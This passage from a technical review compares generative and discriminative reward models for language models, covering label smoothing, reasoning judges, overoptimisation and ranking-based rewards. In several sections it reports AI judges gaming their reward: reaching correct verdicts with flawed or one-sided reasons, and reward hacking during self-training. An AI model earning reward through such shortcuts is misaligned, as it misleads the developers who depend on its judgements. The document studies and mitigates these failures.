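That gives a gap of 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. Beyond this point the push changes direction:

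| Gap d | Push with a hard label | Push with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | −0.098 |

The algebra doesn't depend on the generative format, so the same formula smooths the labels of a discriminative model if the margin m replaces d. When Xie and colleagues tried this, it didn't beat a well-tuned plain loss.

Smoothing limits confidence, but it doesn't prevent memorisation. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, 27 of them exceptions to the general rule, long training with ε = 0.1 brings every pair to a margin of 2.2 in the labelled direction, so the model has memorised all 100 labels. But the weight for specificity stops at 1.0 rather than growing indefinitely, which makes the margin on new pairs almost exactly right for a 73% preference. This match is a coincidence of the chosen ε. With ε = 0.01, the weight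 would stop at 2.1 and the model would be overconfident on new pairs. Iterative data smoothing, by contrast, weakens the labels of the exceptions most.

### Which tokens share the probability

Wang and colleagues divide the probability between A and B only, and compare this with what they call vanilla label smoothing. The paper doesn't define the vanilla version, but the usual method spreads ε over the whole vocabulary. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so with ε = 0.1 the wrong label would receive a target of less than one in a million. The loss would then be lowest when the logits for A and B differ by about 14. The model would learn to put 10% of its probability on irrelevant tokens while remaining almost certain about which response is better.

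The results for the 3-billion-weight model fit this analysis:

| Test | First stage | No smoothing | Vanilla smoothing | Smoothing between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | No | 78.8 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| RewardBench | Yes | 82.1 | 82.5 | 83.6 |
| Unified-Feedback | No | 65.3 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| Unified-Feedback | Yes | 68.4 | 69.1 | 70.6 |

Smoothing between the two labels scored best in every row. It added about 1.5 points on RewardBench, not much more than the chance error of a single comparison, so the consistent lead across rows is better evidence for smoothing than any one gap.

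Wang and colleagues also varied ε for the 8-billion-weight model. RewardBench accuracy peaked at 85.1 with ε = 0.1 and was lower at smaller and larger values. Their account of Unified-Feedback is inconsistent: they write that accuracy rose until ε reached 0.1, but also that it peaked at 71.9% with ε near 0.01. The second statement implies a trade-off between the two benchmarks, because the model with ε = 0.1 scored 70.4% on Unified-Feedback. They chose 0.1 after seeing these test results, so the final RewardBench score may be slightly inflated. Choosing ε on separate held-out pairs would avoid this problem.

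### Where the eleven points come from

At 8 billion parameters, the full recipe raised the RewardBench average from the plain discriminative model's 74.1 to 85.1. The paper's ablations allow a rough estimate of how much each part contributed. The 81.2 in the table is the full score minus the 3.9 points lost without the first stage, assuming that this version kept its label smoothing.

| Model | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 3B | Unified-Feedback, 3B |
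|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 74.1 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| Generative | 80.0 (+5.9) | 78.8 (+6.0) | 65.3 (−3.0) |
| With label smoothing | 81.2 (+1.2) | 80.2 (+1.4) | 66.7 (+1.4) |
| With the first stage as well | 85.1 (+3.9) | 83.6 (+3.4) | 70.6 (+3.9) |

Changing the format accounts for just over half of the 11 points, though partly because of averaging the two orders. The first stage accounts for about a third and smoothing for about a tenth. Adding the parts in the other order barely changes the split at 3 billion weights. On familiar data, the generative model beat the discriminative one only when training included the first stage.

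### Writing reasons before the verdict

A label token indicates which response won but not why. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) train a generative model to write an assessment of both responses before the label. Few datasets contain such reasons, so most of the method is devoted to producing them.

1. Train a separate "preference-proving" model on the 40,500 HelpSteer3 examples that come with human feedback. It reads the input, both responses and the label, and writes a justification for the label.
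2. Use it to write four justifications for each of a million labelled pairs. Keep the one that the label and responses make much more probable than it would be by itself, which filters out stock phrases that would suit any pair.
3. Train the reward model to write the justification and then the label.
4. Let the reward model label 750,000 new pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Keep the 500,000 most confident labels, have the proving model justify them, and train again on everything. Repeat this twice with new pairs.
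5. Finish with training on HelpSteer3 itself.

The fourth step can reinforce the model's own mistakes. Liang, Liu and colleagues warn in *ConsistRM* that self-training of generative reward models is often unstable and open to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task well. In GRAM-R², keeping 700,000 pairs per round gave worse results than keeping 500,000, probably because the extra labels were less reliable.

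The table compares three models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The discriminative and label-only models learned from the same million labelled pairs.

| Test | Discriminative | Generative, label only | GRAM-R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 76.0 | 79.2 | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 70.2 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 78.3 | 81.1 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench, code | 70.1 | 72.5 | 80.6 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 85.4 | 88.6 | 96.2 |
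| JudgeBench, overall | 74.4 | 76.9 | 81.0 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 88.2 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 67.1 | 69.4 | 83.7 |

Little of GRAM-R²'s lead comes from the 1.5 million extra pairs it also trained on. A version trained on those pairs without writing reasons scored 80.4 on RM-Bench, 5.3 points below the full model. The gains are largest where a judge has something to check, such as a calculation or a program, and small in chat.

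The content of the justifications matters as well as their presence. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 labelled pairs, the researchers changed only the model that wrote the justifications. The reward model scored 64.7 on RM-Bench with justifications from GPT-4o, which was prompted but not trained. It scored 74.3 with the trained 14-billion-weight proving model, and 72.6 with a trained proving model no larger than the reward model itself. Learning from human feedback evidently made the justifications more useful.

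All the models trained on this collection, even the 3-billion-weight discriminative one, score between 86 and 94 on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, while no other model in the comparison exceeds 80. The training data may contain similar or identical questions, which makes comparisons with outside models unreliable. Comparisons among models trained on the same pairs would still be valid.

*GRAM-R²*, from the same group as *GRAM*, also undercuts the simple version of *GRAM*'s claim that the generative format protects against overfitting. The label-only generative model did well on RM-Bench but poorly when it had to pick the best of many responses or adapt to a new task. The researchers blame "severe overfitting on the labeled training data", but they don't report the model's accuracy on the training pairs, so shortcuts could equally be responsible.

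Like generative models, reward models that return a score can use written reasoning. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had language models write critiques of responses and gave them to these reward models. Good critiques improved accuracy and reduced the number of labels needed.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The proving model in GRAM-R² is given the label before it writes, so it can produce a plausible justification for a wrong label. Other developers have the reward model write its own reasoning and train it by reinforcement learning. The model judges the same pair several times, and each judgement receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training then makes every word of the higher-scoring judgements more likely.

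Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts can also reward bad reasoning, because a verdict has only two possible values. Suppose a judge finds the real flaw in half of all pairs and guesses on the rest. It gets 75% of verdicts right, but a third of those are lucky guesses, and the reasoning behind them earns the same reward as sound reasoning. This happens less often with mathematics problems that have numerical answers, because bad reasoning rarely produces the right number.

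*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often correct verdicts came with flawed reasons on HelpSteer3 pairs, counting reasons as flawed if their main points didn't match those of the human annotators. Among correct verdicts, 26% had flawed reasons for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a reasoning judge. The mismatch was very rare on mathematics problems. These figures may be somewhat high, because a valid reason the annotators didn't mention counts as flawed.

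Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a finer measure, splitting each human explanation into separate points and computing the share that also appeared in a model's own list of reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini gave about equally accurate verdicts, but o3-mini's lists contained almost 50% fewer of the human points. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models picked the right response. o3's reasons included that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini's included the chosen response's emoji and its statement that it kept to the limit.

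Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse. The share of points from human explanations that they recovered fell from 25% to 21% on HelpSteer3 pairs and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The model learned to earn the reward without checking anything, which is a form of shortcut learning. Verdict accuracy did not reveal the problem, because it was nearly the same during training as for a model also rewarded for its reasons. A developer therefore needs some pairs with human explanations to detect it.

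### Rewarding the reasons as well

Wang, Liu and colleagues' remedy multiplies two rewards:

reward = verdict reward × reasons reward.

The verdict reward is 1 or 0, and the reasons reward is higher when the model's list covers the human points and puts them near the top. A correct verdict with irrelevant reasons now gets no reward. Training with this reward raised the share of human points recovered to 37% on HelpSteer3 pairs and almost eliminated one-sided praise. On creative writing, where other people had written the explanations, the share rose only from 24% to 25%, so part of the improvement was specific to HelpSteer3. Verdicts also improved. A 30-billion-weight Qwen model scored 87.1 on RM-Bench and 82.0 on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9 and 75.7 with verdict rewards alone. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

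*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives the judge a bonus for correct verdicts whose reasons match the human critique. Most datasets have no critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for the other pairs. This model has to be updated throughout the judge's training because the judge's writing style changes. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques was worse than giving none. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the paper reports an average of 64.8% over seven tests with the bonus and 61.6% without it. However, the seven scores listed for the model with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. Each training step took 26% longer.

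Matching a human explanation is a strict standard, since two people can give different good reasons for the same choice. *Judging the Justification* (2026) instead evaluates whether the stated reasons validly support the verdict, and trains the judge to prefer the better-argued of two judgements that reach the same correct verdict. *R-Align* (2026) adds reference judgements that give a valid basis for each decision, and penalises poor justifications even when the verdict is correct. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human critiques into general criteria, which can guide training on pairs that have only a label.

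### Feedback on every word

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, replace the single reward with a signal for each token. They first train three teachers by reinforcement learning on verdicts, one each for mathematics, code and safety. A student model then writes its own judgement of a pair, and the teacher for that subject computes how probable it would have found each token. The signal for a token is

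log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the student gave a word a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.60, the signal is +1.1 and training makes the word more likely. If the student gave it 0.50 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3 and training makes the word less likely. So a judgement that reaches the right verdict can still receive negative feedback on the step where its reasoning went wrong.

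The table shows average accuracy over 16 test sets for students built on two 7-billion-parameter models. The "mixed" model learned from verdict rewards on all three subjects at once.

| Model | From Qwen 2.5 | From a DeepSeek-trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Mixed, verdict rewards | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| RM-OPD student | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Separate teachers, each on its own subject | 77.4% | 75.1% |

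The student beat the mixed model by 3 to 4 points. Much of this advantage seems to come from keeping the subjects separate while training the teachers, so the per-token signal may not be the main reason. When training covered only mathematics, the two methods scored almost the same on mathematics tests, with 84.1% for RM-OPD and 83.9% for verdict rewards. When training covered all three subjects, RM-OPD led by 86.0% to 81.8%.

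Su and colleagues also gave the teachers written criteria that the student never saw, such as solving the problem before comparing the answers. This raised average accuracy by 1.7 points and made the judgements about a quarter longer. Outside the three subjects, RM-OPD did better than the mixed model on general chat but worse on one of two creative-writing tests.

The original weakness remains because the teachers learned from verdicts alone. A teacher that reaches correct verdicts by poor reasoning will pass that reasoning on to the student word by word, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the student copies a teacher's confident errors. They measured the accuracy of the verdicts and examined a few judgements in detail, but didn't measure how often a correct verdict came with sound reasons.

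## Using the verdicts to choose responses and train a model

In the tests so far, reward models judged pairs of responses that had not been chosen using their scores. In practice, developers use the scores to choose which response a user sees or to train a chatbot. This is a harder test, because picking the highest-scoring responses also picks ones that the reward model overrates.

Suppose one in 200 egg answers contains a confident invented detail that makes the reward model score it above all the others. Only about 1% of random pairs include such an answer, so the fault lowers held-out accuracy by at most one percentage point. But a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 4 answers will pick a faulty one 2% of the time, and this rises to 71% with 244 answers. Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because it makes the faulty answers more common.

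### How far optimisation can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and used them to select responses or train a chatbot. As optimisation continued, the score the large model gave the responses first rose and then fell.

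Simple random error can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions, then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance).

If true quality and scoring error have equal variances, a response that scores 3 points above the mean is, on average, 1.5 points above it in quality. Selecting more strongly for high scores would still improve quality, but by less than it raises the scores. A fall in quality therefore means that errors are unusually large or systematic among the highest-scoring responses.

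Gao and colleagues also found that training the reward model for four passes instead of one made no difference to the true score after optimisation, while training it on four times as many pairs improved the score substantially. Their labels had no random noise, so the reward model had no wrong labels to memorise during the extra passes.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a rule for how much optimisation a dataset can support. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the optimised chatbot from the original, or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons if that is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the useful divergence by only about 2.3. The rule closely fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights.

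### GRAM's best-of-n test

To compare *GRAM* with its baselines, Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate up to 244 responses to each question in AlpacaEval2. Each reward model picked one response, and two other models, a proxy scorer and a reference scorer, scored the picks. The proxy scorer was trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, which was also used to train the competing models. The reference scorer was trained on AlpacaFarm, whose preferences are closer to the test questions.

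For the best of k responses, the divergence from the original chatbot is

log k − (k − 1)/k.

This gives 0.6 for 4 responses, 1.8 for 16, 3.0 for about 54 and 4.5 for 244.

The discriminative model's picks earned high proxy scores but lower reference scores, so they suited the training source better than they suited AlpacaFarm. Past a divergence of 3, the baselines' reference scores declined, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overoptimisation. *GRAM* did well on both scores and largely avoided the decline. The baselines included generative models, so the generative format alone didn't prevent the decline.

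The reference scorer is a discriminative model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If discriminative models share some errors, the scorer would tend to miss those errors in the other discriminative models' picks, so its being discriminative probably doesn't explain *GRAM*'s lead. But it can misjudge unusual responses, and its score is only an indirect measure of quality.

### GRAM's reinforcement learning test

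The same researchers trained a Llama 3.1 8B chatbot with PPO against several reward models. With the baseline reward models, the reference score began to fall early in training while the proxy score kept rising. With *GRAM*, both scores rose. GPT-4 then compared the chatbots' answers with those of a fixed opponent.

| Reward model used in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
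| None (before reinforcement learning) | 4.56% | 3.08% |
| Discriminative, text loss | 5.32% | 4.13% |
| Generative, plain | 6.75% | 5.80% |
| Generative, fixed embeddings | 8.01% | 7.82% |
| Generative, label smoothing | 8.82% | 7.94% |
| *GRAM* | 12.63% | 11.12% |

*GRAM*'s lead is well beyond chance, and longer answers don't explain it. The evidence comparing generative and discriminative formats is much weaker. If the test used AlpacaEval2's 805 questions, the gap between the plain generative model and the discriminative one is about 12 questions, which could be chance. The table has no plain discriminative model. GPT-4 is also a generative judge, so it may share errors with the generative reward models, but *GRAM* led under both GPT-4 and the discriminative reference scorer.

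Wang and colleagues suggest another reason for the generative models' success. Generative scores are relative to a reference answer, whereas discriminative scores include an arbitrary constant for each question, which can make training less stable. If that is the reason, the generative models' advantage should shrink under a training algorithm that removes the constant.

### Why label-token probabilities make poor rewards

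GRPO is such an algorithm. The chatbot writes a group of responses to one question, and each response's reward becomes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. *RRC* used GRPO with groups of eight and took the probability of the label token, after written reasoning, as the reward. In this setting, its generative models lost most of their lead over discriminative ones. With 8-billion-weight reward models, the chatbot trained with the generative model scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval2, compared with 33.2% for the one trained with the discriminative model. On WildBench, another test of chatbots, it scored lower, at 48.3 against 49.8.

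The first of the two causes they give is that once a model has written, for example, "the second answer is wrong", its verdict is nearly determined, so the probability of the label token moves close to 0 or 1. In a related model that judged one response at a time, 42% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46% were above 0.9.

GRPO can make this worse. Suppose four responses all beat the reference, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97. Their advantages are 0.90, −0.30, 0.90 and −1.51. Differences of a hundredth or two, which may be noise, determine which responses the chatbot learns to repeat.

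The second cause is that confidence in a win doesn't measure how much better the response is. A response identical to the reference except for one corrected spelling mistake is certainly better, but only slightly. A much better explanation may be harder to judge and so get a lower probability of winning. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a more certain win means a larger gap in quality, which doesn't hold here.

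Removing the written reasoning should ease the first problem, but it also takes away the model's chance to check the answers. The chatbot's AlpacaEval2 score hardly changed, at 35.1%.

### Counting wins among four responses

*RRC* addresses this by using only the verdicts. The reward model compares every pair of responses in the group, and each response earns 0.1 for every other response it beats. To reduce noise, the model can judge each pair several times and take a majority vote.

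Suppose the chatbot writes four egg answers, P, Q, R and S, and the reward model votes eight times on each pair:

| Pair | Votes | Winner | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and S | 8–0 | P | 8 |
| Q and S | 8–0 | Q | 8 |
| P and Q | 7–1 | P | 6 |
| R and S | 7–1 | R | 6 |
| Q and R | 6–2 | Q | 4 |
| R and P | 5–3 | R | 2 |

Response P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. All three also beat S, so they tie with two wins and a reward of 0.2 each, while S gets 0.

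To resolve the cycle, the algorithm accepts the verdicts in order, from the largest lead to the smallest. After the first five, P ranks above Q and Q above R, so P must rank above R. The last verdict puts R above P, so the algorithm drops it. The final order is P, Q, R, S, with rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

This order contradicts 9 of the 48 votes. Dropping either of the other two verdicts in the cycle would have produced an order that contradicts 11 or 13. The shortcut finds the order with the fewest contradictions here, though it doesn't always. In the experiments, resolving cycles added 0.6 points on AlpacaEval2 with the 3-billion-weight reward model and 1.9 with the 8-billion-weight one.

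When the order is consistent, four ranked responses always get 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, whether P is slightly better than Q or far better. Win counts then can't reflect how far apart two responses are in quality, although Wang and colleagues argue that they do. *ArenaRL* (2026), which turns tournament rankings of AI agents' work into rewards, also spaces the ranks evenly.

### Comparing responses with fixed anchors

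The second version of *RRC* compares each response with a set of anchors, answers that a fixed reference model generated before training began. A response earns a reward of 0.1 for each anchor it beats. If P beats seven of eight anchors, Q six, R two and S none, their rewards are 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so the reward gap between Q and R is now larger than the gap between P and Q.

The anchors provide a fixed standard throughout training, but if every response to a question beats every anchor, the rewards are equal and the chatbot learns nothing from that question. Eight or 16 anchors were enough for a substantial gain, and 256 gave no further benefit.

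The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter reward models. Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot scored 27.4% on AlpacaEval2 and 6.4% on ArenaHardV2, a set of 500 difficult requests.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative score | 33.2% | 7.4% | 8.2 hours |
| Label-token probability | 35.8% | 7.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Label-token probability, no written reasoning | 35.1% | 8.0% | Not reported |
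| Win counts | 38.7% | 9.0% | 13.2 hours |
| Win counts, eight votes | 40.0% | 10.4% | 15.2 hours |
| Anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 10.6 hours |
| Anchors, eight votes | 41.3% | 11.2% | 11.8 hours |

The best version raised the AlpacaEval2 score from 35.8% to 41.3%. The paper's headline gain on ArenaHardV2, from 8.0% to 11.2%, is measured from the version without written reasoning. That gain amounts to 16 of the 500 requests, which is weak evidence by itself, but the ranking methods also led on WildBench and with smaller reward models.

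Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Wang and colleagues tested 3-billion-parameter reward models and gave the probability method as many judgements as the ranking methods used. The ranking methods still scored higher on AlpacaEval2, with 36.4% for win counts and 35.8% for anchors, compared with 30.1% for averaging the probabilities and 32.8% for majority voting.

The researchers didn't compare *RRC* with ranks based on discriminative scores, which a developer could get by sorting the eight responses or counting how many anchors each response outscores. Neither method needs written judgements, so if either worked as well as *RRC*, the gain would come from using ranks and not from the generative model. The researchers also kept the version of each chatbot that did best on a validation set, so the table can't show whether quality would have fallen with longer training.

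### What each format costs

The compute needed to score a group depends on the number and length of the judgements. The table gives the number of judgements for groups of 8 and 16 responses, with one vote each.

| Method | Judgements for m responses | m = 8 | m = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | m | 8 | 16 |
| Compare each with the next, in a ring | m | 8 | 16 |
| Use one response in the group as the reference, both orders | 2(m − 1) | 14 | 30 |
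| Use a separate reference, both orders | 2m | 16 | 32 |
| Compare all pairs, one order | m(m − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| Compare all pairs, both orders | m(m − 1) | 56 | 240 |
| Compare with eight anchors, one order | 8m | 64 | 128 |

*RRC* states that the computation needed to compare all pairs of m responses is proportional to m log m, but its formula for the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2, grows with the square of m. It also presents anchors as the method that needs less computation, but they require fewer judgements only when there are fewer than (m − 1)/2 anchors. With the eight responses and eight anchors in its main experiments, the anchor method needs 64 judgements, while comparing all pairs needs 28. The reported training times are nevertheless shorter with anchors, so developers should time both methods on their own hardware.

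*Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that when methods save computation by comparing fewer pairs, a response's reward depends on which responses it is compared with. In a ring, a mediocre answer between two poor ones wins both of its comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a ring, with a reward model that also rates each response separately. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a similar reward model but compared all pairs to get a better training signal. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a compromise in which one randomly chosen response serves as the reference for the rest of the group.

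When only the best response matters, *GRAM* offers a search with fewer comparisons. The search keeps the best response so far and compares it with each remaining response in turn, so 244 responses need 243 comparisons. If the verdicts contain a cycle, however, the winner depends on the order in which the responses are compared.

Written reasoning multiplies all of this computation. If each judgement takes 300 tokens, comparing all pairs of eight responses with eight votes per pair takes about 67,000 generated tokens per question, whereas a discriminative model reads the eight responses and generates no text.

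A reward model can also write out its reasoning only for difficult pairs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained a model to give an immediate verdict and to reason in writing only when that verdict was uncertain. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 84.3 over three benchmarks, compared with 84.2 when it always reasoned and 77.6 when it never did. It used 22.5% fewer tokens than when it always reasoned, but only 6.2% fewer on JudgeBench, where most pairs are hard. A discriminative model of the same size averaged 83.2, though it was trained on far more preference data.

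The same paper reports that discriminative models do better than generative ones on RM-Bench's Easy pairs and worse on its Hard pairs. A model that relies on style would produce the same pattern, so this result doesn't show that discriminative models are better at simple questions.

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative model to write a critique and a score for one response at a time. For each preference pair, the model writes several critiques of both responses, and each critique earns a reward based on how well its score separates that response from the other one. Once trained, the model needs only m judgements to score a group of m responses. Song, Xie and colleagues report that it produces better chatbots than pairwise generative models do, with much less computation.

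A discriminative model remains the better choice when a developer has to score large groups of responses, needs answers quickly, or serves users whose questions resemble the training data. Generative comparison is easier to justify for small groups and for answers that need checking, such as calculations. For best-of-n with hundreds of responses, a developer could use a discriminative model to choose the top eight and a generative model to compare them. The shortlist would still contain the responses that the discriminative model overrates most, so the generative model would have to rank them lower.

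### What benchmark accuracy predicts

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a good guide to its best-of-n results. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between a model's *RewardBench 2* score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. The researchers used PPO to train the same Tulu 3 chatbot with each of 17 reward models, five of which are shown in the table. Before PPO, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. The last two columns cover different tasks, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

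| Reward model's starting model and data | *RewardBench 2* | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu, Tulu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu data, overtrained | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, Tulu data with labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The most accurate reward model barely improved the chatbot, while one that scored 23 points lower raised its average by six points. Among reward models that shared the chatbot's starting model and had trained on similar questions, any benchmark score from about 50 to 69 led to nearly the same result, so the benchmark identified only the very bad ones. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with four other measures of accuracy.

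They attribute the poor results to the reward model having either started from a different line of language models than the chatbot or learned from different kinds of questions. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own starting model, rather than simply downloading the high-scoring model itself.

These 17 reward models were all discriminative, so the finding may not hold for generative ones. *RRC* provides weak evidence on this, because it used its 3-billion-weight Llama reward models to train both a Llama and a Qwen chatbot. On AlpacaEval2, the discriminative model added 0.7 points for Qwen and 3.1 for Llama, while anchors with eight votes added 8.7 for Qwen and 10.1 for Llama. On WildBench, however, the discriminative model helped both chatbots equally, by about two points.
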